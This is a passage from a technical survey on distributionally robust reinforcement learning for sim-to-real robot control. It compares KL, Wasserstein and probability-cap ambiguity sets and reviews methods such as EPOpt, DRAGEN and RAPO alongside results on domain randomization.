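### Rare and excluded simulators

The three sets differ most in how they handle simulators that are unlikely under p₀. The table gives the highest probability that the adversary can assign to the extreme simulator when its probability under p₀ is 5 percent, 0.01 percent or zero, with the other two simulators kept in their original proportion.

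| Ambiguity set | p₀ gives 5% | p₀ gives 0.01% | p₀ gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability cap, α = 0.30 | 16.7% | 0.03% | 0 |
| KL ball, κ = 0.24 | 25.8% | 4.6% | 0 |
| Wasserstein ball, r = 0.2 | 25% | 20% | 20% |

The cap keeps a rare simulator rare. The KL ball lets its probability grow by a much larger factor, about 460 in the middle column, but the simulator still matters less than it would if it had started out common. In the Wasserstein ball, rarity makes almost no difference, because the Wasserstein distance depends on how much probability moves and how far, not on how probable the simulator was at the start.

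One complaint about the worst-case objective was that it ignores how unlikely the worst simulator is. CVaR fully addresses this complaint and the KL ball mostly does, but the Wasserstein ball addresses it only by limiting how much total probability the adversary can move. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the adversary's budget covers a weighted sum of the moving cost and the KL divergence. Putting a lot of probability on a rare scenario then uses up the budget even if the scenario is close to a common one.

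The last column shows that only the Wasserstein ball lets the adversary put weight on simulators that p₀ excludes. The cap limits q to a multiple of p₀, which is zero wherever p₀ is zero. The KL divergence contains the ratio q/p₀, which becomes infinite if q is positive where p₀ is zero, so no finite budget allows it. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) criticizes KL balls for this reason, saying they leave out too many relevant distributions.

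This limitation is important for sim-to-real transfer. If p₀ covers friction coefficients from 0.4 to 1.0, training over a KL ball cannot prepare a robot for a floor with a coefficient of 0.2, even with κ = 100. The designer has to give p₀ a wide enough range before choosing the budget.

The frictionless floor from an earlier section shows both sides of the matter. Suppose p₀ gives it probability 0, every walking policy gets −100 on it, and it lies 1 unit beyond the extreme simulator. The scores under the KL ball and the cap don't change at all. Under the Wasserstein ball with r = 0.2, they become:

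| Policy | Without frictionless floor | With frictionless floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 48 | 48 |
| Balanced | **68.25** | **60.1** |
| Cautious | 50 | 31.25 |

The fast policy's score stays the same because it already gets −100 in the extreme simulator, which is closer. The cautious policy's score drops the most because its good performance in the extreme simulator doesn't help on a floor where it also falls. An impossible task still affects the scores, but it no longer decides the outcome by itself the way it did under the worst-case objective.

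Excluded values also cause trouble when p₀ comes directly from measurements. Suppose an engineer measures the friction of ten robots' feet and gives each of the ten values probability 0.1. The true distribution is presumably continuous, so it gives probability to values the engineer never measured, and its KL divergence from p₀ is infinite. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) warns that KL balls typically fail to contain the unknown distribution with any stated confidence, whereas Wasserstein balls of a suitable size can. Fitting a smooth curve to the ten measurements avoids the infinite divergence, but the engineer then depends on the curve having the right range.

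Some other measures related to KL divergence allow excluded simulators. Swapping the two arguments gives KL(p₀, q), which stays finite when q adds new simulators but becomes infinite if q drops one that p₀ includes. With a budget of 0.24, the adversary can give excluded simulators a total probability of up to 1 − exp(−0.24), or about 21 percent. Kuhn and colleagues call this set the "likelihood ambiguity set". In numerical tests of this divergence, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* found worst-case distributions that split into disconnected pieces, and described the Wasserstein ones as more realistic.

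Sets that only reweight p₀ are easier to use in practice, because training can draw simulators from p₀ as usual and give more weight to those in which the controller performs poorly. A Wasserstein adversary has to search for harmful simulators that may never be drawn from p₀, which brings back some of the difficulties of training against a worst-case adversary.

### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

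In much of the reinforcement learning literature, "distributionally robust" describes a different problem, in which the distribution of the next state is uncertain. Chi and colleagues define distributionally robust reinforcement learning this way, as do Ramesh, Sessa and colleagues (2023) in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Large State Spaces*. The latter present it as a response to the sim-to-real gap. Li and Shapiro (2023) also apply the name to uncertain transition probabilities in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*. However, *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust MDPs* (2020) uses it for Xu and Mannor's form and calls the next-state problem a robust Markov decision process, as we do here.

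In the table, P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s, and P₀(s, a) is the same distribution in the nominal simulator.

| | Distribution over simulators | Distribution over next states |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | max over π, min over q: E[J(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from q | max over π, min over P: J(π, P) |
| KL limit on the adversary | KL(q, p₀) ≤ κ | KL(P(s, a), P₀(s, a)) ≤ ρ for every s and a |
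| What the designer supplies | A distribution over many simulators | One nominal simulator |
| Where the budget applies | Once per episode | At every state and action |

A full set of next-state probabilities P is itself a simulator, because it fixes how the system responds to every action. The right-hand objective maximizes the return in the worst simulator of a set, so it is worst-case robustness with a rectangular uncertainty set. The KL divergence only determines the shape of that set. The name makes sense for a single step, where the adversary does choose a distribution over next states, but the objective does not include how likely one simulator is compared with another.

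The same budget can have very different effects in the two problems. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps to cross a floor and falls with probability 0.001 at each step, so it completes the crossing about 90 percent of the time. A next-state budget of ρ = 0.01 lets the adversary raise the chance of falling to about 0.008 at every step, which reduces the completion rate to about 44 percent. With a budget of κ = 0.01 over simulators, the adversary could raise the probability of the running example's extreme simulator from 5 percent to about 8.4 percent, and could make this change only once for the whole crossing.

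The next-state ball also depends on how much randomness the nominal simulator contains. Ramesh and colleagues model the next state as a function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ, shifting its center by δ produces a KL divergence of δ²/(2σ²) nats, so the adversary can shift the next state by up to σ√(2ρ) at every step. With ρ = 0.02 this is a fifth of a standard deviation, and the effect resembles a small push. If the simulator has no noise, the KL ball contains only the nominal simulator, so the adversary cannot change the next state at all, even if the simulated robot has half the mass of the real one.

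An adversary that chooses next states can also combine incompatible physics, as in the earlier example of the level floor and the ramp. A distribution over simulators prevents this because each episode uses a single simulator throughout.

One can write the problem of an uncertain distribution over simulators as a next-state problem by treating ξ as a hidden part of the starting state. The adversary may then alter only the random draw that starts the episode, not any later step. This restriction makes the adversary much weaker than a rectangular one, but it also removes the independence between steps that the robust Bellman equation requires. A method that solves the next-state problem therefore doesn't automatically solve the original one, even though both are called "distributionally robust".

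## How are controllers trained against a worst-case distribution?

The worst-case distribution usually differs between policies, so it keeps changing as a controller learns. A training method therefore has to alternate between estimating which simulators should now get more weight and improving the policy under those weights. The main methods differ in how they convert poor returns into weights and in whether they can add simulators that p₀ leaves out.

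### Fixed weights

A designer can avoid the search by choosing the weights once. Derman, Mankowitz and colleagues (2018), in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient*, did this to get away from the caution of worst-case training. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Let the policy take an action in the nominal simulator.
2. Calculate which state would come next in each simulator of a small set.
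3. Average the critic's values for those states, using the fixed weights.
4. Update the critic and the policy from the reward plus this average.

A worst-case version would use the lowest value in step 3 instead of the average.

On a cart that balances a pole, Derman and colleagues used five pole lengths and weighted them at random. The ordinary controller did well near the nominal length, but its return fell at extreme lengths. The worst-case controller was steadier but did worse than the soft-robust one near the nominal length. The soft-robust controller also beat the ordinary one on longer poles. Results were similar for a pendulum with ten possible masses, but they varied so much that the researchers scored each controller by its best 200-episode average, which hides bad runs.

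Derman and colleagues point out that their weights stay constant whatever rewards the policy receives, and they leave an adaptive adversary to future work. Their method therefore maximizes an average, as domain randomization does, and its robustness depends on the weights the designer chooses. With p₀ as the weights, the method would still produce the fast policy in the running example.

The averaging in step 3 also treats the pole's length as if it changed at every step. This shortcut can change which policy looks best, as in the earlier example of pushing and stopping a cart.

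### Training on the worst episodes

EPOpt lets the weights follow the policy. Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, set out to maximize CVaR, the average return over the worst fraction α of cases. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Draw simulators from p₀ (240 in the experiments).
2. Run one episode in each with the current policy.
3. Keep the fraction α of episodes with the lowest returns.
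4. Update the policy on those episodes alone, using TRPO.

With α = 0.1, the update uses the worst 24 of 240 episodes and discards the rest. Discarding the better episodes does the reweighting, so there is no need to calculate the worst distribution.

For small α, training was unstable if the better episodes were discarded from the start. Reinforcement learning makes actions from good episodes more likely and actions from bad ones less likely, so a policy that learns only from its worst episodes gets little guidance about what works. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore began with α = 1, which keeps every episode, and lowered it later.

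The main test used the one-legged Hopper with uncertain torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. The table gives returns over a grid of these parameters. A return above 2,500 roughly means Hopper finished the episode without falling.

| Training | Average | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with mean parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 |
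| α = 1 (all episodes) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 |
| α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 1,969 |
| α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,259 |
| α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 |
| α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 |

Keeping only the worst tenth of the episodes (α = 0.1) instead of all of them (α = 1) more than doubled the 10th percentile of returns and reduced the average by only 5 percent. More than a quarter of the returns were below 2,500 with α = 1, compared with fewer than a tenth with α = 0.1. Keeping the worst half did not raise the low percentiles, and reducing α to 0.05 barely raised the 5th percentile and lowered the average further.

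EPOpt optimizes a slightly different objective from the one Rajeswaran and colleagues state. Their formula ranks simulators by average return, but the algorithm ranks single episodes, which can go badly because of the simulator's physics or bad luck, such as an awkward starting position.

To see the difference, suppose the balanced policy in the running example stumbles in a tenth of its episodes in the typical simulator. Its return is −5 when it stumbles and 95 otherwise, so its average there is still 85. For simplicity, assume its return in each of the other two simulators always equals its average in that simulator.

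| Episode | Share of all episodes | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Typical, with a stumble | 7% | −5 |
| Extreme | 5% | 20 |
| Slippery | 25% | 75 |
| Typical, no stumble | 63% | 95 |

With α = 0.1, EPOpt keeps all the stumbles and three-fifths of the extreme episodes, so 70 percent of its training data comes from the typical simulator. Ranking simulators by their averages, instead of ranking individual episodes, would give equal shares of extreme and slippery episodes and none from the typical simulator. The policy scores 2.5 when episodes are ranked and 47.5 when simulators are ranked.

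Protection against stumbles is useful, but it means α no longer reflects only the designer's uncertainty about the physics. Running several episodes in each simulator and ranking the averages would reduce the problem, but would take several times as much simulation. Luck probably mattered little for the finished Hopper policy, since the 10th percentile of its return within each simulator was close to the average for that simulator, though it may have mattered more earlier in training.

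EPOpt can only select from the simulators that p₀ produces. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this limit by fixing the torso mass at 6 during training and varying the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when training varied the mass too.

Rajeswaran and colleagues also proposed correcting p₀ with data from the target machine. After each episode, the method weights many parameter values by how well they match the recorded motion, then fits a new distribution. In a test that started with p₀ far from the truth, Hopper passed a return of 2,500 after 5 episodes and had a good policy after 11. They estimate that learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 episodes. However, the target was another simulator with the same form as the training simulators.

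### Alternating between the distribution and the controller

EPOpt either keeps an episode or drops it. Abdulsamad, Dorau and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertain Dynamics via Relative Entropy Trust-Regions*, instead calculate the worst distribution in a KL ball. They work with trajectory optimization, which computes a controller from equations of motion instead of by trial and error. Their method minimizes cost, so the adversary tries to raise it. The loop is:

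1. Hold the controller fixed and find the distribution over model parameters, within the KL budget, that gives the highest expected cost.
2. Hold that distribution fixed and improve the controller, with a limit on how far it may move from the previous one.
3. Repeat.

Step 2 has a limit because complete best replies can make the two sides cycle or diverge, as in the earlier max-min examples.

Step 1 uses exponential tilting, the solution for a KL ball given in the previous section. If the equations of motion are linear, the cost is quadratic, and p₀ is Gaussian (bell-shaped), then the tilted distribution is also Gaussian, so the method only has to compute its mean and spread. For nonlinear machines, the method approximates the motion with linear equations around the current path.

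Tilting can break down in this setting. Suppose a parameter θ has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and the cost grows like θ². The tilted density is then proportional to

exp(−θ²/(2σ²)) × exp(θ²/η)

If η is below 2σ², the second factor grows faster than the first one shrinks. Their product therefore has an infinite integral and can't be a probability distribution. Abdulsamad and colleagues avoid this by moving toward the worst distribution in small steps until the budget runs out.

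The adversary in Abdulsamad and colleagues' method is stronger than one that picks a single distribution for the whole run, because it may choose a different parameter distribution at each time step. The budget limits the sum of the divergences. Choosing at each step makes the calculation manageable, because each choice then affects only later steps. But the researchers acknowledge that this approach doesn't match the errors in a model whose parameters stay constant.

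The first test was a 1-kilogram mass on a spring, which the controller had to move to a target within 75 steps. The budget was 750 nats, or about 10 per step. Ten nats are enough to shift the mean of one Gaussian parameter by about 4.5 standard deviations. The adversary used most of the budget in the first 20 steps. A controller optimized for p₀ alone reached the target faster when p₀ was correct, but overshot badly under the disturbance. The robust controller was slower, but the disturbance barely affected it. A simulated car with uncertain steering and acceleration showed the same pattern.

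In these comparisons, Abdulsamad and colleagues computed the worst disturbance for the ordinary controller and applied it to both controllers. This favors the robust controller, which was not tested on its own worst distribution. They also interpolated between p₀ and the disturbance, and found that the ordinary controller had the lower cost only close to p₀.

### Generating harder environments

Reweighting cannot help with conditions that p₀ excludes. A Wasserstein ball includes such conditions, but training against it requires finding the harmful ones and deciding how far they are from the known ones. DRAGEN, the method in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (Ren and Majumdar, 2021), uses neural networks for both. It is for environments with features that a short list of numbers can't describe, such as the shape of an object that a robot has to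 pick up.

DRAGEN starts with a set of example environments and a policy trained on them. It then repeats these steps, 30 times in the experiments:

1. Measure the policy's cost in every environment in the set.
2. Train an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an environment into a short vector z and the other rebuilds the environment from z. Train a third network to predict the policy's cost from z.
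3. Pick some environments and change their vectors gradually in the direction that raises the predicted cost, with a penalty for moving far.
4. Rebuild environments from the changed vectors and add them to the set.
5. Continue training the policy on the enlarged set.

Step 3 follows from the one-variable formula for the Wasserstein ball, which replaces each simulator with the one that is worst for the policy after subtracting a penalty for distance from the original. Here the distance is between vectors, so the designer doesn't have to define how different two mugs are. Ren and Majumdar also limit how quickly the predicted cost can change with z. Two environments with very different predicted costs must then be far apart, so the distance reflects differences that matter for the task.

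In practice, DRAGEN does not use a Wasserstein ball of fixed size. Ren and Majumdar found the number of changes in step 3 hard to tune, so they stop when the predicted cost has risen by 20 percent of its range. The new environments also join the set from which the next round starts, which moves the center of the ball. The finished policy therefore has no guarantee for a stated radius around the original examples.

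One task was to swing up a pendulum using a camera mounted on it, which faced a picture with a colored landmark. The test pictures had landmarks in other positions or of other sizes. Scores run from 0 for a pendulum that never moves to 1 for a controller given the true state.

| Landmark | DRAGEN | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Closer to the center | 0.43 | 0.36 |
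| Farther from the center | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Smaller | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Larger | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The alternatives were training on the original pictures alone and adding two kinds of visual noise to them. In a version of the task with handwritten digits as backdrops, removing the limit on the cost predictor lowered the score for all seven digits. Changing the vectors at random instead of toward higher cost also lowered all seven scores, though only negligibly for the digit 3.

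Ren and Majumdar also trained grasping policies in simulation, then tested three policies per method on a real Franka Panda arm with 40 common objects.

| Objects added in training | Success rates of the three policies |
|---|---|
| DRAGEN | 97.5%, 97.5%, 95% |
| An existing collection of varied grasping objects | 92.5%, 90%, 90% |
| Random combinations of simple shapes | 90%, 90%, 90% |
| None | 85%, 85%, 82.5% |

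DRAGEN's weakest policy did better than the best policy from any other method, but by only one object in 40. Ren and Majumdar suggest that its objects were more useful because they looked realistic, whereas the random combinations were irregular and made training harder. The policies trained with a fixed friction coefficient of 0.3, and DRAGEN varied friction only to measure how hard each object was to grasp. These results therefore support the approach for unfamiliar shapes but not for errors in mass, friction or delay.

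### Reweighting simulators and individual steps

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine an adversary that reweights simulators with one that acts at every step. Their method, RAPO, uses a fixed collection of simulators with different parameters. It updates the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that, like TRPO, restrains each change. The loop is:

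1. Run the current policy in the nominal simulator and record what happens.
2. For each recorded step, draw several possible next states from the collection, favoring simulators with high weights.
3. Combine the critic's values for those states into a pessimistic average, and use it to train the critic and the policy.
4. Score every simulator again and recalculate the weights.

RAPO computes the weights in step 4 by exponential tilting, using scores in place of returns. It multiplies each simulator's original probability by exp(−score/η) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Physicists call the resulting distribution a Boltzmann distribution and η its temperature.

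RAPO finds the temperature η at which the divergence from p₀ equals the budget κ. Lowering η always increases the divergence, unless all the scores are equal, so RAPO can use bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of an interval and keeps the half that contains the answer. In the running example, with κ = 0.24 and the balanced policy's returns as the scores, the divergence is 0.08 at η = 50, which is too low, and 0.53 at η = 25, which is too high. At the midpoint, 37.5, it is 0.17, still too low, so the next value tested is 31.25, where it is 0.28. The search settles at about 33.2, the value given in the previous section.

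To avoid running complete episodes in every simulator to measure its return, RAPO takes a sample of recorded states and actions, advances each simulator by one step, and scores it by the critic's average value for the resulting states. One step changes little, so the scores differ much less than full returns would. Only the order and proportions of these differences matter, because halving them all would halve η and give the same weights. A fault that builds up slowly, such as an oscillation caused by delay, may hardly affect the score unless the critic has learned to recognize its early signs.

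The step-level adversary in step 3 applies the one-variable KL formula to the critic's values for the sampled next states, with a separate budget for each step. The right temperature depends on the state and action. For example, a large push may be risky only if a pendulum is heavy. RAPO trains a network to predict the temperature, then uses bisection to fit the prediction to the budget. Small errors in the temperature barely change the result, because the formula peaks at the right temperature and is nearly flat there. Kim and Sreenath prove that an error of size d changes the result by at most a constant multiple of d².

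A step-level KL adversary has no effect in a single noise-free simulator, so RAPO draws the next states from several simulators. But the adversary can then favor a heavy load at one step and a light one at the next, so the physics may change within an episode. Kim and Sreenath note that their tests, by contrast, fix the physical parameters within each episode.

In the hardest test, a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers) had to guide a load on a cable along a curved path. In training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to 0.5 meters long. The test outside this range used a 0.5-kilogram load (almost twice the drone's mass), a 1-meter cable, and random disturbances up to twice as strong as in training.

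| Method | Error in training range (cm) | Error outside range (cm) | Crashes outside range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without robust training | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Domain randomization | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Adversarial training (Pinto and colleagues' method) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

RAPO had by far the smallest error outside the training range and performed almost as well as ordinary PPO within it. Its real advantage may be larger, because the errors cover only successful episodes, which leaves out some of the other methods' worst runs, the ones that crashed. A crash meant hitting the ground, tilting by more than 60 degrees or straying more than 1 meter from the path.

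The crash rate of zero is uncertain. Kim and Sreenath state that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but rates of 12 and 16 percent are impossible with exactly 20, so the real number of episodes may be higher. With 20 episodes, a true crash rate of up to about 14 percent would still be compatible with seeing no crashes.

The theory does not explain this success either. No KL budget lets the worst-case distribution assign probability to a 0.5-kilogram load if training never includes one. RAPO's good performance with that load is extrapolation, which the tests support but the worst-case guarantee does not cover.

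To find out which part was responsible, Kim and Sreenath removed the simulator weights, the temperature network, or both. Removing either one made the policies less robust, and removing both caused the steepest decline outside the training range, which suggests that both parts contribute. However, these tests used four simulated walking and running robots, not the quadrotor. The version without the network still calculated a temperature, using a search with a limited number of steps, so that comparison may measure how well RAPO sets the temperature more than whether it needs a step-level adversary.

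RAPO requires more computation per update than PPO because it uses many simulators. A moderate number seems to be enough. On the simulated Ant, the normalized return rose from 0.50 with 4 simulators to 0.62 with 16, and was 0.61 with 32.

### Choosing among trained policies

A worst-case distribution can also help after training. The reward usually levels off but continues to fluctuate, which leaves an engineer with many saved policies that score about equally well in simulation. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, propose ranking them as follows:

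1. Run each policy in the simulator and record how often it visits each state.
2. Find the distribution over those states that gives the lowest average reward, within a limit k on its divergence from the recorded one.
3. Prefer the policy whose lowest average is highest.

The adversary here reweights the states a policy visits rather than the simulators. Khor and Weng describe the limit as a KL budget, but their calculation uses the chi-squared divergence, which is stricter because it is never smaller than the KL divergence. In the running example, the worst distribution for the balanced policy has a KL divergence of 0.24 from p₀ and a chi-squared divergence of about 0.89.

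Khor and Weng present a proof that, for any k, this ranking is at least as likely to be correct as one based on plain simulated averages. The proof's first step is that reweighting lowers the variance of the reward, but the running example contradicts this. For the balanced policy, the variance of the return is about 203 under p₀, about 740 under the tilted distribution with κ = 0.24, and about 700 with a chi-squared limit of 0.89.

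Under p₀, nearly all the returns are 75 or 85, and the rare return of 20 adds little to the variance. Tilting makes that return common, so the returns become more spread out. As 1/η rises from zero, the variance at first rises if the third central moment (the average cubed deviation from the mean) is negative, and falls if it is positive. The moment is negative when a few returns are far below the rest, which is also when robustness matters most. The variance falls to zero once the budget is large enough to put all the weight on the worst case.

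The proof next concludes that the worst-case average is closer to the real one because its error has a smaller upper limit. This doesn't follow either, because the error itself can still be larger. If p₀ is exactly right, for example, the plain averages correctly rank the fast policy just above the balanced one, but the worst-case averages of 39 and 66 reverse the order. The method may still rank policies better when the simulator is wrong, depending on how it is wrong.

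The case for it therefore rests on experiments with a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Khor and Weng ranked 13 policies by how well the robot stepped in place, then compared this ranking with several predicted rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Predictions from plain simulation had a correlation below 0.25, as did those from simulation with a trained attacker pushing the robot. The worst-case average reached 0.55 at the best value of k. With 13 policies, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur by chance about 5 percent of the time for a single k chosen in advance, and more often when the best k is picked afterward.

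In another test, the robot walked over foam pads, baseballs and plastic discs under five different policies. When Khor and Weng scored overall performance, plain simulation predicted the real ranking perfectly, and the worst-case average did not make the prediction worse. When they scored only stability, the ranking from plain simulation had a correlation of −0.3 with the real one. The worst-case average raised the correlation to 0.3 when the simulated robot walked undisturbed, and to as much as 0.9 when random forces acted on its feet and ankles. With only five policies, however, a random ranking has a 5 in 120 chance of reaching a correlation of 0.9 or more.

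## Is training on uniformly drawn simulators already robust?

Training against a worst-case distribution takes extra computation and settings. Plain domain randomization, which maximizes the average return over one fixed distribution, sometimes gives the same protection. In the running example, suppose the designer ignores p₀ and draws the three simulators with equal probability. The average returns are then 20 for the fast policy, 60 for the balanced one and 50 for the cautious one, so plain domain randomization selects the balanced policy.

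The balanced policy also averages at least 60 under every distribution in which a worse floor is never more likely than a better one. Any such distribution is a mixture of three: one with only the typical floor, one with the typical and slippery floors equally likely, and one with all three floors equally likely. The policy averages 85, 80 and 60 under these, so its average is lowest under the uniform distribution.

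### When the uniform distribution is the worst

Lagoa and Barmish proved a more general result of this kind in *The uniform distribution*. They consider a fixed controller and a list of parameter errors, each within a known range on either side of zero. The controller either meets a requirement, such as stability, or fails it. The acceptable region is the set of all error combinations for which it succeeds. Nobody knows the distribution of the errors, but it has to satisfy three conditions:

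- The errors are independent of each other.
- Positive and negative errors of the same size are equally likely.
- The probability density never rises as an error gets larger.

Lagoa and Barmish had manufacturing in mind. A capacitor with a nominal value of 50 microfarads is as likely to come out at 48 as at 52, and less likely to come out at 60.

Their uniformity principle applies to acceptable regions that are convex and symmetric. A convex region contains the straight line between any two of its points, and a symmetric one contains the opposite of each of its points. For such a region, no distribution that meets the three conditions gives a lower probability of success than the uniform one.

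This follows from two facts. First, every allowed density for one error is a mixture of uniform densities over intervals centered on zero, so the probability of success is an average of the success rates over boxes centered on the nominal point. At least one of these boxes has a success rate no higher than the average. Second, slices through a convex, symmetric region never grow as they move away from its center. Enlarging a box therefore never raises the share of it that is acceptable, so the largest box has the lowest success rate.

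An engineer can then estimate the worst probability of success by drawing uniform samples, without knowing the real distribution. Lagoa and Barmish applied a variant of the principle to the earlier polynomial example. They estimated that the probability of stability was at least 0.9994 for every allowed distribution, close to the 0.9995 they had found for uniform errors.

The uniformity principle requires independent errors, so it does not cover a hidden common cause like the one that raised that polynomial's risk of instability to about 14 percent. Lagoa and Barmish also treat a case with dependent errors, but they assume that all directions of error are equally likely, which excludes a common cause that pushes errors in one direction.

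### When a narrower distribution is worse

The first step of the argument works for an acceptable region of any shape. It leads to the truncation principle, under which an engineer can find the lowest probability of success by considering only uniform distributions over boxes centered on the nominal point. The box that gives the lowest probability may be smaller than the full range.

Suppose a single error lies between −1 and 1, and the controller fails only when the size of the error is between 0.1 and 0.3. The controller succeeds on 80 percent of uniform draws over the full range, but on only 33 percent of uniform draws between −0.3 and 0.3, because the failures lie close to the nominal value.

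Lagoa and Barmish found the same effect in an amplifier circuit with two uncertain capacitors, whose output must not exceed 96.3 volts. Uniform draws over the full ranges gave a success probability of 0.6912. The worst allowed distribution gave about 0.486, so the uniform estimate was 42 percent too high. That distribution kept the capacitors within intervals 0.34 and 0.55 microfarads wide, centered in ranges 0.94 and 3.8 microfarads wide, so more precise manufacturing could make this circuit fail more often.

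With two uncertain parameters, Lagoa and Barmish could search a grid of box sizes for the worst one. They note that this becomes impractical with many parameters.

Domain randomization maximizes an average return instead of a probability of success, so the shape of the return curve matters too. If each additional unit of error reduces the return more than the last, the curve is concave and the uniform distribution gives the lowest average. If the curve is convex, the average is lowest when the parameter always has its nominal value. Lagoa and Barmish illustrate this with a network of nine resistors, seeking the highest average ratio of output to input voltage. Uniform draws for all nine resistors gave an average of 0.1554. The true maximum was 0.1864, which required keeping three resistors at their nominal values, even though those three had the widest ranges.

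### Judging a controller and training one

These results apply to evaluating a finished controller, not to training one. Lagoa and Barmish acknowledge this and list design as a subject for future research. Training changes the policy, which changes the acceptable region and so may change the worst distribution.

There is still a useful connection. Let u be the uniform distribution, Q a set of distributions that includes u, and π_u the policy with the highest average return under u. If u is also the worst distribution in Q for π_u, then for every other policy π

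min over q in Q of E_q[J(π_u, ξ)] = E_u[J(π_u, ξ)] ≥ E_u[J(π, ξ)] ≥ min over q in Q of E_q[J(π, ξ)]

So π_u has the best worst-case average over Q, and training against an adversary could not improve that average. In the running example, the balanced policy meets this condition if Q contains the distributions in which worse floors are never more likely than better ones.

The condition can fail after a small change. Suppose there is also a policy for poor grip that returns 40 on the typical floor and 80 on each of the other two. It averages about 67 over uniform draws, so domain randomization selects it over the balanced policy. But if every floor is typical, it averages only 40, while the balanced policy never averages less than 60 under any distribution in Q. An engineer therefore must look for the worst distribution after training, and with a neural network there is no general reason to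 expect a convex acceptable region.

### How well an average protects each simulator

In *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) asked how far a policy trained with domain randomization can fall short on the real system. They measured this shortfall as the policy's regret there, which they call the "sim-to-real gap".

A policy that maximizes the average return also minimizes the average regret, because the best possible return in each simulator doesn't depend on the policy. So if some policy has a regret of at most C in every simulator, the policy that maximizes the average return has an average regret of at most C. Since regret is never negative, its regret in any one of M equally likely simulators is at most M × C. If the simulators are not equally likely, the limit for a simulator with probability p is C/p.

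This explains why averaging protects poorly against high regret in rare simulators. The fast policy's average regret under p₀ is only 11.25, but the limit on its regret in the extreme simulator is 20 times as high, and its actual regret there is 150.

Chen and colleagues then construct policies with a small C. If every pair of simulators responds clearly differently to at least one action in some state, the policy tries those actions, rules out simulators that don't fit the results, and then acts optimally for the one that remains. The gap over a task of H steps then grows roughly like (log H)³. If some simulators are too similar to tell apart, Chen and colleagues use a different construction, and the gap grows roughly like √H, as in Hu and colleagues' guarantee for linear systems. They also show that for some sets of simulators no policy can avoid a gap of this order.

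These guarantees assume that one of the simulators matches the real system and that training finds the policy with the best average performance across the simulators. They also assume that the system can get from any state to any other within a limited expected number of steps. A legged robot that can't get up after a fall violates this last assumption, and without it the gap can grow in proportion to H.

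The limits also weaken as the number of simulators grows. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that, for clearly different simulators, the limit grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of simulators, so ten times as many raise it more than a thousandfold. The paper attributes this partly to ignoring data from the real system, and studies fitting the distribution to such data instead.

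For a continuous range of parameters, Chen and colleagues replace p with the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one, and assume that the policy's return changes smoothly among such simulators. Doubling the ranges of ten independent, uniformly drawn parameters reduces that probability by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The upper bound on the gap can then rise by a similar factor, although the actual gap may be much smaller.

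A good average is also weak evidence of safety. *SPiDR* (2025) notes that a controller that keeps a safety cost below a limit on average over randomized simulators isn't guaranteed to do so on the real system. For example, a policy that always falls on the extreme floor and nowhere else meets a 5 percent limit on falls under p₀, but it would fall every time if the real floor were extreme.

### Results for linear systems

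Chen and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, stress that most robot controllers choose from a continuous range, such as any motor voltage between −10 and 10. For continuous actions, the clearest results concern linear-quadratic control, where the next state is

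x′ = Ax + Bu + noise

Here x is the current state and u is the action. The cost adds up the squares of both, so the controller has to keep the state near zero without using large actions.

In *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) estimate A and B from N experiments and compare three ways to use the estimate. The first treats it as exact. The second, which they call robust control, minimizes the largest regret over a confidence region around the estimate. The third draws systems uniformly from the same region and minimizes their average cost.

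With enough data, the excess cost of domain randomization falls in proportion to 1/N, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. The upper bound for robust control is also proportional to 1/N, but it can be much larger because it multiplies the effect of the most harmful direction of error by the number of parameters, while the bound for randomization adds up the effects of each direction. If only one of ten directions matters, the bound for robust control is about ten times as large. Fujinami and colleagues suspect that this difference is real but have not proved it.

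Robust control has the advantage when data are scarce. In one example, the state grows by a factor of 1.05 at each step without control, but the estimated factor is 1.01. The best controller for the estimate subtracts only 0.0424 times the state, so the state still grows by a factor of about 1.008 per step. Robust control stabilizes the system if the confidence region contains the true value and stays between 0.3 and 1.8. In simulations of a system with three state variables, both robust control and domain randomization needed fewer experiments to stabilize it than treating the estimate as exact. Fujinami and colleagues could prove this kind of advantage only for robust control.

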